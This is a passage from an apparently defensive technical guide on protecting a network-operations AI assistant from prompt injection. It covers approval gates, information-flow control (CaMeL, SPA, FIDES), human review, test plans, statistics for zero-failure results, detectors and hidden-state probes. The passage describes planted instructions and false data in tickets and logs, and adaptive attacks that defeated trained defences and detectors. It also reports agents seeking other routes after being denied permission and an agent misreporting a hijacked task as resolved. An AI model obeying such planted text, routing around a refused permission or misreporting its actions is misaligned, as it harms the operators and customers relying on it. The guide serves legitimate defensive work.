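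The blanket block disabled the configuration tool, so it stopped all 30 attempts to make approved changes (ten changes with three models). It missed 12 attacks on the network layout because it covered only configuration changes. The policy gate allowed all 30 approved changes and restricted access to the layout as well.

The gate blocked 198 of the 240 proposals, the same number that had led to unsafe actions without a defence, so it did not make the models any harder to fool. It replaced each blocked call with a harmless one, with fetching logs as the first option. The agent therefore still did something useful in 99.17% of the attack scenarios.

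### A claimed approval and a recorded one

Suppose an engineer asks the assistant why a branch office is losing packets. A note in the ticket claims that the change manager approved a new configuration for the branch router this morning. The model believes the note and proposes the change. In a second case, the change-management system holds request 4417, which approves a particular configuration for that router between 02:00 and 04:00, and the model proposes it at 02:30. The gate that Shayoni and colleagues built would make the same six checks each time:

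| Check | The ticket claims approval | Request 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the record show an active approval? | No | Yes |
| Does the record contain a change request number? | No | Yes |
| Is this the approved tool? | No tool on record | Yes |
| Is this the approved device? | No device on record | Yes, the branch router |
| Is this the approved configuration? | No configuration on record | Yes, an exact match |
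| Is the maintenance window open? | No window on record | Yes |
| Result | The gate blocks the change and fetches logs | The change runs |

The manager in the first case might really have approved the change by telephone, but the gate would still block it until somebody entered the approval in the record. This delay is a drawback of the defence, and a company needs a quick way to record emergency approvals so that engineers aren't tempted to switch the gate off.

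The gate also rejects a record that only partly matches. Shayoni and colleagues took the ten approved changes and altered their details, for example by substituting the wrong device or letting the window expire. The gate blocked all 90 faulty versions and allowed the ten correct ones. Checking the exact configuration is especially important because, if the gate checked only the tool, device and time, an attacker could wait for a genuine maintenance window and get the model to apply a different configuration.

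### Protecting the records and the route to the tool

The gate's score of zero is to be expected, because the gate refuses any configuration change without a matching approval and none of the attacks had one. Only a fault in the gate could have let such a change through. The experiment shows that the code enforced its rule and that the agent stayed useful. It does not test an attacker who can alter the approval record, and the gate would run that attacker's change as readily as a legitimate one.

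The check therefore works only if the record is protected from tampering. An agent that can edit the change-management system could approve its own proposals, so it should have no tool for doing this. If the system keeps an approval field next to customers' comments, only the approvers' accounts should be able to write to that field. The gate should also fetch the record directly instead of accepting a copy from the model. A signature from the approver would help the gate detect later changes.

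The gate must also control every route to the device. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after someone denies them permission. An assistant that also has a general command-line tool may use it to make the change the gate has just refused.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) closes off such routes by letting only one trusted program, the executor, perform outside actions. Each approval is tied to a message authentication code (MAC) over the complete request, including the user, session and arguments, so the executor rejects the request if any detail, such as the recipient of an email, has changed since approval. It also rejects old or reused approvals.

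On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, this system reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 31.48% to 0.64%. The agent completed 60.82% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.10%. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every permitted action is what the user wanted. For example, if the policy allows any recipient, the executor will send a report even if the recipient is wrong.

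### A permitted action with an attacker's value in it

An assistant might have permission to email fault reports to a supplier and take the supplier's address from the latest ticket. If an outsider has put a different address in the ticket, the assistant will use a permitted tool to send the correct report to the wrong person. A gate could compare the address with a list of known contacts, but it would need a similar list for every argument an attacker might supply.

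Several permitted actions can also together have a forbidden result. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Looking up the network layout and opening a supplier ticket may each be permitted, but together they can disclose the layout to the supplier. Shayoni and colleagues did not test such sequences, because each of their scenarios ended after one tool call.

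Information-flow control addresses both problems by labelling data and carrying the labels through every step. An integrity label records how far to trust a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When software combines two values, a and b, it computes

trust(result) = min(trust(a), trust(b))

readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b).

A summary of a stranger's email is therefore as untrusted as the email, and a report that draws on two files can go only to people allowed to read both. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks these labels against the tool's policy. The code can reject the address in the example because it came from an untrusted ticket, without checking whether the address is false.

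Once a model has read even one untrusted sentence, anything it writes could depend on that sentence, so a strict policy would bar it from every consequential action. A network assistant could be barred as soon as it opened its first log. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proposes storing untrusted results in named variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, so the model's context stays trusted.

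### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this idea to a complete program. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The system works as follows:

1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
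2. The program fetches the email and gives it to a second model, which has no tools and can return only an email address.
3. The software running the program records that the address came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the software checks whether the policy trusts that address. If it doesn't, the software can ask the user.

In 2023, Willison proposed separating the two models. In his design, planted text could not affect which tools the system called, but it could still make the second model return the attacker's address. CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value came from.

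Much of the protection comes from the tracking. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with CaMeL's policy checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one group of tests succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. In one task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out any instructions in the file, which an attacker could exploit when the checks were off. Keeping the file away from the planner didn't prevent this, because the user had delegated authority to the file.

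*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) measured the cost for agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on individual agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

More capable models tended to lose less with CaMeL, but the pattern is uneven. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 performed almost equally without it, yet one lost 21.4 percentage points and the other 5.4. A company would need to measure the loss on its own model and tasks.

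Some of the loss comes from compatibility problems. In the runs for *MetaPermit* (2026), CaMeL often stopped an attack without completing the user's task. This happened in 5,581 attack cases, and the agent made at most two tool calls in 4,706 of them. The model in those runs, MiniMax-M2.7, did not reliably produce the programs that CaMeL needs. An agent that stops working is safe from injection, so a low attack rate means little unless the number of completed tasks is reported with it.

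A fixed plan is poorly suited to fault diagnosis because each result often determines what to check next. CaMeL could handle the slow-link example if the initial plan included fetching both the traffic figures and the port description. The second model could then explain them to the engineer. It would be much harder to plan an investigation in which a log entry reveals which of 200 devices to inspect. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner read a variable's contents in such cases, but the planner then loses access to tools that require a trusted context.

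### Checking SPA's whole plan before it runs

SPA, the system from Girrens and Wang, also writes its complete plan before any tool runs. It then checks every flow of data in the plan against the tools' policies. If any step fails the check, none of the plan runs. The planner gets no second attempt, so it cannot keep revising an unsafe plan until a version passes.

The check also covers the conditions that determine whether an action runs. Suppose a plan restarts a port only if a ticket is marked urgent. No text from the ticket appears in the restart command, but whoever wrote the ticket decides whether the restart happens. SPA therefore gives the restart the same low trust as the ticket and rejects the plan if restarting a port requires more trust.

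SPA also keeps the labels on stored results. The invoice that arrived on Monday is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay it. The planner sees its own description of the stored item, written on Monday, but never the contents.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on a version that spreads each task over several requests:

| Test | Flow checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
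|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the one-request test, the flow checks stopped four more attacks out of 949 but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. The test is a limited measure of whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it mainly used planted instructions, which the fixed plan already resists, and barely tested the flow checks against altered account numbers or other false data. In the test with several requests, SPA had rejected the plan in two of the runs recorded as successful attacks, so at least part of the remaining 0.2% is due to the benchmark's scoring.

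About 53% of the one-request runs stopped at the flow check, usually because the plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. Many legitimate jobs need to do this. For example, an agent that pays invoices may have to take the account number from an invoice, which comes from outside. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate trust requirement for each argument, or raising a value's trust after an explicit check. A payment agent could compare the account number with the company's supplier records, and a network assistant could compare a port number with an inventory that only staff can edit.

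Newer designs may reduce task completion less. On a set of open-ended tasks, *Kairos* (2026) reports 51.7% completion with its defence and 53.3% without it, while successful attacks fell from 37.8% to 1.7%. During attacks, the defence reduced completion more, from 55.5% to 37.1%. In a separate test, attacks that the researchers had optimised against Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time.

### When a person should decide

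Trusted records won't settle every case, and many products already ask a person to approve each consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this changes how to judge the drawbacks of flow control. Earlier comparisons measured protected agents, which had to work alone, against unprotected agents that could act without approval. If the realistic alternative is an agent that must ask before every consequential action, flow control saves people work. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, it reduced approval requests across the completed tasks from 48.2 to 18.8, with similar completion rates. The study had no human reviewers and assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop attacks.

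Their own agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who overlooks one planted instruction gives it authority over everything that follows. Endorsement therefore suits a short document that the user can read in full, but not a long log or a web page with hidden text.

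In the experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions individually approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the agent's task (40.3%). In the initial sample of 94 people, permission rules that users wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval did. This is a reason to have the staff who manage network changes write the gate's rules, rather than the assistant's users.

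Frequent requests for approval make careful review less likely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted with automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, some of which also involved automatic approval. For example, a prompt might show the command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

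*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. It contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests and reads them all with one who gets hundreds and misses the malicious one near the end. This comes from modelling, not from observing people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both identify this problem, known as approval fatigue, as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause it. A network assistant is especially exposed to such attacks, because an outsider who can trigger alerts may also be able to trigger approval requests.

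Repeated approval is also weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that it may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. If software starts approving an action automatically because an engineer has accepted it fifty times, it may be basing a permanent rule on approvals the engineer gave out of fatigue.

Human approval is most useful when a company reserves it for rare, serious actions that it can't settle from the records. The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the attacker. For the branch router, an approval prompt that repeats the model's explanation would only pass on the ticket's false claim. A better prompt, generated by ordinary code, would show the current and proposed configurations, state that no approved change exists, and identify the ticket as the source of the new configuration. Kolluri and colleagues similarly recommend showing the data's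 source and trust level.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reviewers who have the expertise to judge the output and do not benefit from approving it, and suggests rotating them between tasks to limit fatigue. An engineer trying to close a ticket before the end of a shift is therefore a poor choice to approve the assistant's fix. A second engineer who agrees to the change should use a personal login to enter the approval in the change-management system, where the gate can check it against the exact device, configuration and time.

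## Testing the defences and reading the results

A policy gate is ordinary code, so a team can test it like any other program, for example by giving it an approval for the wrong device. A model is harder to test because it can respond differently each time it reads the same text. The team therefore needs to run each test many times and decide in advance what counts as a failure.

### A test plan for one assistant

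Take the hosting company's network-operations assistant, which checks customers' websites, investigates alerts and writes a morning report. The team should test a copy of the system in which the tools record each request without carrying it out. The plan needs at least these seven kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What the team sets up | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Planted command | A harmless test instruction in a field that outsiders can write to | The assistant makes no tool call that its task did not require |
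| Planted false fact | A false cause for a fault, in the same field | The assistant proposes no change until a source that outsiders cannot write to confirms the cause |
| Delayed effect | Test text in a website's headers during an hourly check | The next alert ends as it would have without the text |
| Ordinary work | Last month's real alerts, with no attack | The diagnosis is correct |
| Odd but honest text | A customer's ticket that contains instructions to the company's staff | The assistant finishes the task and raises no alarm |
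| Approved high-risk work | A restart with a valid approval on record | The restart request goes through |
| Unapproved high-risk work | The same restart after the approval has expired | The gate blocks it |

The team should repeat the planted tests for every combination of input and job in its inventory. For example, the assistant reads its own notes in all three jobs, so the notes need three sets of tests. The team should also record whether the planted text reached the model in each run.

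Scores should come from the record of tool calls, since the assistant's reply can be misleading. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent reported the problem as resolved after it had redirected the domain's traffic to the attacker. A reply may also quote a planted command to warn the engineer about it, and a search for that wording would wrongly count the warning as a failure. The assistant writes the morning report without tools, so the team has to check that report's statements against the true figures instead.

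Even a score based on tool calls depends on which calls count. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of combined defences, used two measures. With no defence, attackers achieved their exact goal in 13.3% of attacked runs. The figure rose to 53.9% when the study also counted runs with any call that could change outside data, such as sending a message. The narrow measure misses attacks that partly succeed, while the broad one includes changes that the user asked for. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the details of each call, such as the recipient or file, with what the user's request authorised. A network team can do this by listing the permitted calls and arguments for each test before running it.

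The team should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions, a tool or the software that collects the logs. The effect of a defence can vary widely between models. In the same study, one pair of defences reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 2.5 percentage points with Gemini-2.5-Flash, but by 15 points with Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Reading a zero

Suppose the hosting company has eight combinations of input and job, writes six test texts for each, and runs every text five times. None of the 240 runs ends in a failure. The policy gate that Shayoni and colleagues tested also had no failures in 240. A true failure rate of 1% would still produce no failures in 240 runs about 9% of the time, so the team needs to know how high the true rate could plausibly be.

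The Wilson interval answers this. For an observed failure rate p̂ in n runs, it contains every true rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When p̂ is zero, squaring both sides and dividing by p gives

p ≤ z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / 243.84 ≈ 1.58%.

If the true rate were as high as 1.58% and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0158)¹⁰⁰). Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,840 runs without a failure, and at that rate an attacker would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

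Real attempts are not independent, so the 80% could be wrong in either direction. An attacker who sends the same ineffective text 100 times gains little, and the company may notice the early attempts and start removing that sender's text before the model reads it. But an attacker can change the text after each failure, and a text that has worked once will probably work again.

The company's own runs are not independent either, because they cover only 48 distinct cases, each run five times. If the repeats always agreed, the team would in effect have 48 results, and the upper bound would rise to 7.4%. For the policy gate, the code itself is better evidence than these runs.

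An upper bound calculated from test results applies only to attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. Treating all 720 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.53%, and counting only the 72 scenarios gives 5.1%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for Auto Mode that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. No statistical formula could have predicted this from the firm's results, because its scenarios did not include an attack like his.

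### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses the same texts on every version of a system, so it can show whether a change helped. In an adaptive test, people who know how the defence works write and revise texts to defeat it. A company needs both, because an attacker needs only one text that works.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the choice of test can matter. It re-examined five published defences using two sets of language tasks. The first covered seven kinds of work, such as summarising text and detecting spam, and the second consisted of multiple-choice questions. Each attack placed one task inside the data for another, which gave 4,900 combinations in the first set and 1,000 in the second.

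Two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign (a forerunner of the Meta-SecAlign models), train a model to ignore instructions in data. Their developers had measured success mainly with a single planted instruction. Jia and colleagues used many different instructions and scored how well the model carried out the planted task from 0 to 1. A lower score is better for the defender. The table gives the result for each set of tasks, with the language tasks first.

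| Llama 3 8B | Score on ordinary tasks | Existing handwritten attack | Existing automated attack | Automated attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 and 0.45 | 0.52 and 0.46 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 and 0.35 | 0.03 and 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.88 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 and 0.34 | 0.06 and 0.14 | 0.24 and 0.72 | 0.46 and 0.88 |

Both defences appear to work well if tested only with the handwritten attack. In general, defences that rely on fine-tuning have failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. The training also made the models noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. But the automated attacks are a severe test, because they used the model's internal calculations, which an outsider attacking a commercial service would not have. Jia and colleagues also ran them on only 50 and 25 combinations, because they take so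 much computing.

The results for GPT-4o-mini, which has OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training, show the risk of relying on one kind of task. Direct commands to call an attack harmless never worked on this model in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling test, but the handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it.

The other two defences were detectors, which researchers often rate by AUC (also called AUROC). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hostile text a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a deployed detector needs a threshold to turn each score into a yes or no, and AUC does not depend on that threshold.

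Attention Tracker looks for signs that a model's attention has moved from the user's instruction to a planted one. On the multiple-choice questions, it ranked hostile texts above almost all the clean ones, with an AUC of 1.00, but missed 69% of attacks because their scores fell below its threshold. Meta's PromptGuard (unrelated to the Open RAN defence of the same name) had an AUC of 0.92 on the language tasks and caught every attack, but it also flagged 89% of clean texts. Pasquini and colleagues had found the opposite fault in a Meta detector, which raised no false alarms but missed the attacks.

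Attention Tracker made no errors on the language tasks under the existing attack. When Jia and colleagues adapted the attack to it, the detector missed 66% to 96% of the texts, depending on how much of each text they could change.

### Running several defences together

Since every defence misses something, a company may want to use several. Chen and colleagues built DefenseComposer to test such combinations. Their 13 defences included delimiters, filters, checks on proposed actions and programs that remove commands from tool results. They tested 66 set-ups: an undefended agent, each defence alone, and ordered combinations of two to four. They ran each set-up on AgentDojo 40 times without attacks and 240 times with them, using Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent. They also tested three of the combinations against attacks tailored to them, with 100 runs each.

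| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | Not applicable |
| Delimiters, and a filter that limits the available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Action check and one cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Markers on outside text, action check and two cleaners | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The difference between 0.4% and 0.0% is a single attack out of 240, so the fixed test gives no good reason to prefer four defences to two. The agent with two defences completed 31 ordinary tasks, while the agent with four completed 2. The agent with four defences was safe from the fixed attacks largely because it hardly did anything, and it was no safer against tailored attacks.

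Chen and colleagues examined the 38 ordinary tasks that failed with four defences in place and attributed 30 of the failures to the defences interfering with each other. In a test of two of these defences, one marked outside text by adding characters to it, which altered a file's identifier. The file tool then looked for the altered identifier and reported that the file did not exist. Exempting identifiers from the marking fixed this. In a network, the same fault could affect device names and port numbers, which an assistant has to copy exactly.

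Repairing the defences let agents complete more ordinary tasks. Keeping a record of where each piece of cleaned text came from raised the four-defence agent's completion rate from 5.0% to 35.0%, still less than half the undefended agent's rate, and no fixed attacks succeeded. In a separate test, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra repaired six pairs of defences using rules drawn from earlier failures, and completion of ordinary tasks rose from 66.7% to 100%. Each pair had only eight ordinary tasks, so this is better evidence that such faults can be repaired than that the repaired systems never fail.

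Chen and colleagues also had another model search for attacks on the same three combinations, allowing up to five attempts per task. Against each combination, it succeeded on one task out of eight or ten. Many of the texts it found looked like ordinary data, such as updated contact details. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing the full combination with smaller versions on fixed tests, then attacking the full combination adaptively. A company that reorders its defences should repeat both steps.

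### Detecting an attack from the model's internal state

The detectors above judge the text or the model's attention to it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, used the numbers that a model computes while it reads. Each layer of a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate program that takes the hidden state h just before the model starts to respond and computes

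P(injection) = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers trained each probe to recognise whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, regardless of whether the model obeyed it.

The researchers tested eight open-weight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. On tasks, attacks and agent instructions that the probes had not seen in training, the probes' AUC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test data to choose the best layer for each model.

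They don't show how many false alarms a company would get, either. Suppose a probe caught 95% of hostile log entries and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, and one entry in 1,000 was hostile. In 100,000 entries, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. A company would need to set the probe's threshold using its own logs and measure both missed attacks and false alarms on them.

The adaptive tests also have a gap, because the researchers did not optimise texts directly against the probe's score. With two models, the probes kept an AUC of at least 0.956 when attackers rewrote their texts or asked the model not to represent the attack internally, but the rewriting aimed to control the agent. Attention Tracker had looked perfect until Jia and colleagues optimised texts directly against its score.

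A model can obey a planted instruction even when its hidden states show that one is present. Dong and colleagues therefore had the software start the model's reasoning with a short warning about injection whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. They compared this with adding a reminder to every tool result, using eight difficult combinations of task, attack and instructions. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the share of ordinary tasks completed.

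| Model | No defence | Reminder after every tool result | Warning triggered by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2%, 65.6% | 18.2%, 68.0% | 2.9%, 69.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0%, 70.6% | 15.0%, 66.3% | 7.0%, 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6%, 92.4% | 0.1%, 89.0% | 0.0%, 89.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9%, 91.4% | 0.0%, 93.5% | 0.0%, 91.8% |

The probe made a large difference for the two weaker models. For the other two, the simple reminder did almost as well as the probe and needed no access to the model's internals.

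Customers of a commercial model cannot read its hidden states, but they may be able to run a second model as a detector. A probe on Qwen3-8B, a small model, detected injections in other agents' records about as well as those agents' own probes did. Such a detector could suit a repair agent that seldom meets hostile text. Firewall logs often contain hostile text, so an alarm that it is present would seldom help a model that reads them. The probes were trained on planted instructions, so the results are weak evidence of whether a probe would notice a false capacity figure.

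### Where the strongest models stand

Developers publish injection results in system cards, their safety reports on new models. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. The indirect result is the relevant one for a model that reads logs. If these figures are shares of attempts, almost 3 in 100 indirect attempts succeeded, compared with about 1 in 10,000 direct attempts.

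Anthropic's models have been getting better at resisting prompt injection. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing the June system card, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The meaning of this figure depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success. If attackers broke only 0.41% of scenarios after all 200 attempts, the protection is far stronger. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. A review of the next system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

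These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a company using either newer model should look for figures on that model. The card for Fable 5.2 covers prompt injection in agentic systems in section 5.2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The reader should also check which safeguards were on during testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A security team with access to Mythos therefore shouldn't assume that a result measured on Fable applies to its own set-up.

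*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, provides an outside test of Google's models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but one success is enough to show that a zero attack success rate on the other benchmarks did not mean Carbon was immune.

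None of these numbers can replace a test on network data. The Fable 5 figure comes from coding, and PromptArmor's tasks come from office work. OpenAI reports a single percentage for indirect injection, without separating web pages from log entries, HTTP headers or port descriptions. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, changing only the form of a web page changed the success rate severalfold. A strong published result is a good reason to shortlist a model, which the company can then test on its own channels.

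### What a reviewer should ask for

Someone who has to approve a deployment will often receive a single percentage. Before accepting that the system is protected, the reviewer should ask for the following evidence:

- **Results for each channel.** The team should report every combination of input and job in the inventory separately, because a good average can hide one field that always works for an attacker.
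- **Records of tool calls.** The reviewer should read some complete runs, with the arguments of each call, and check that the scoring was right.
- **The number of distinct attacks.** The report should separate these from repeats and give an upper bound alongside any zero.
- **An adaptive test.** People who did not build the defence should have attacked the whole system with full knowledge of it. The report should state how many attempts they had.
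- **Completed work.** The same configuration should have handled ordinary tasks and approved high-risk changes, with a completion rate for each.
- **Both error rates for any detector.** The team should have measured misses and false alarms on the company's own logs, at the threshold it will use.
- **A test of the gate without the model.** Engineers should have sent forbidden requests straight to the gate, to show that it holds even when an attacker fully controls what the model proposes.
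- **Exact versions and dates.** The model, instructions, tools and safeguards in the test should match those in service, and somebody should be responsible for testing again when one of them changes.

If some of this is missing, the reviewer can approve a narrower deployment. The hosting company could let its assistant diagnose faults with read-only tools and no outward connection, leave restarts to its engineers, and add the restart tool once the adaptive test and the gate test are done.
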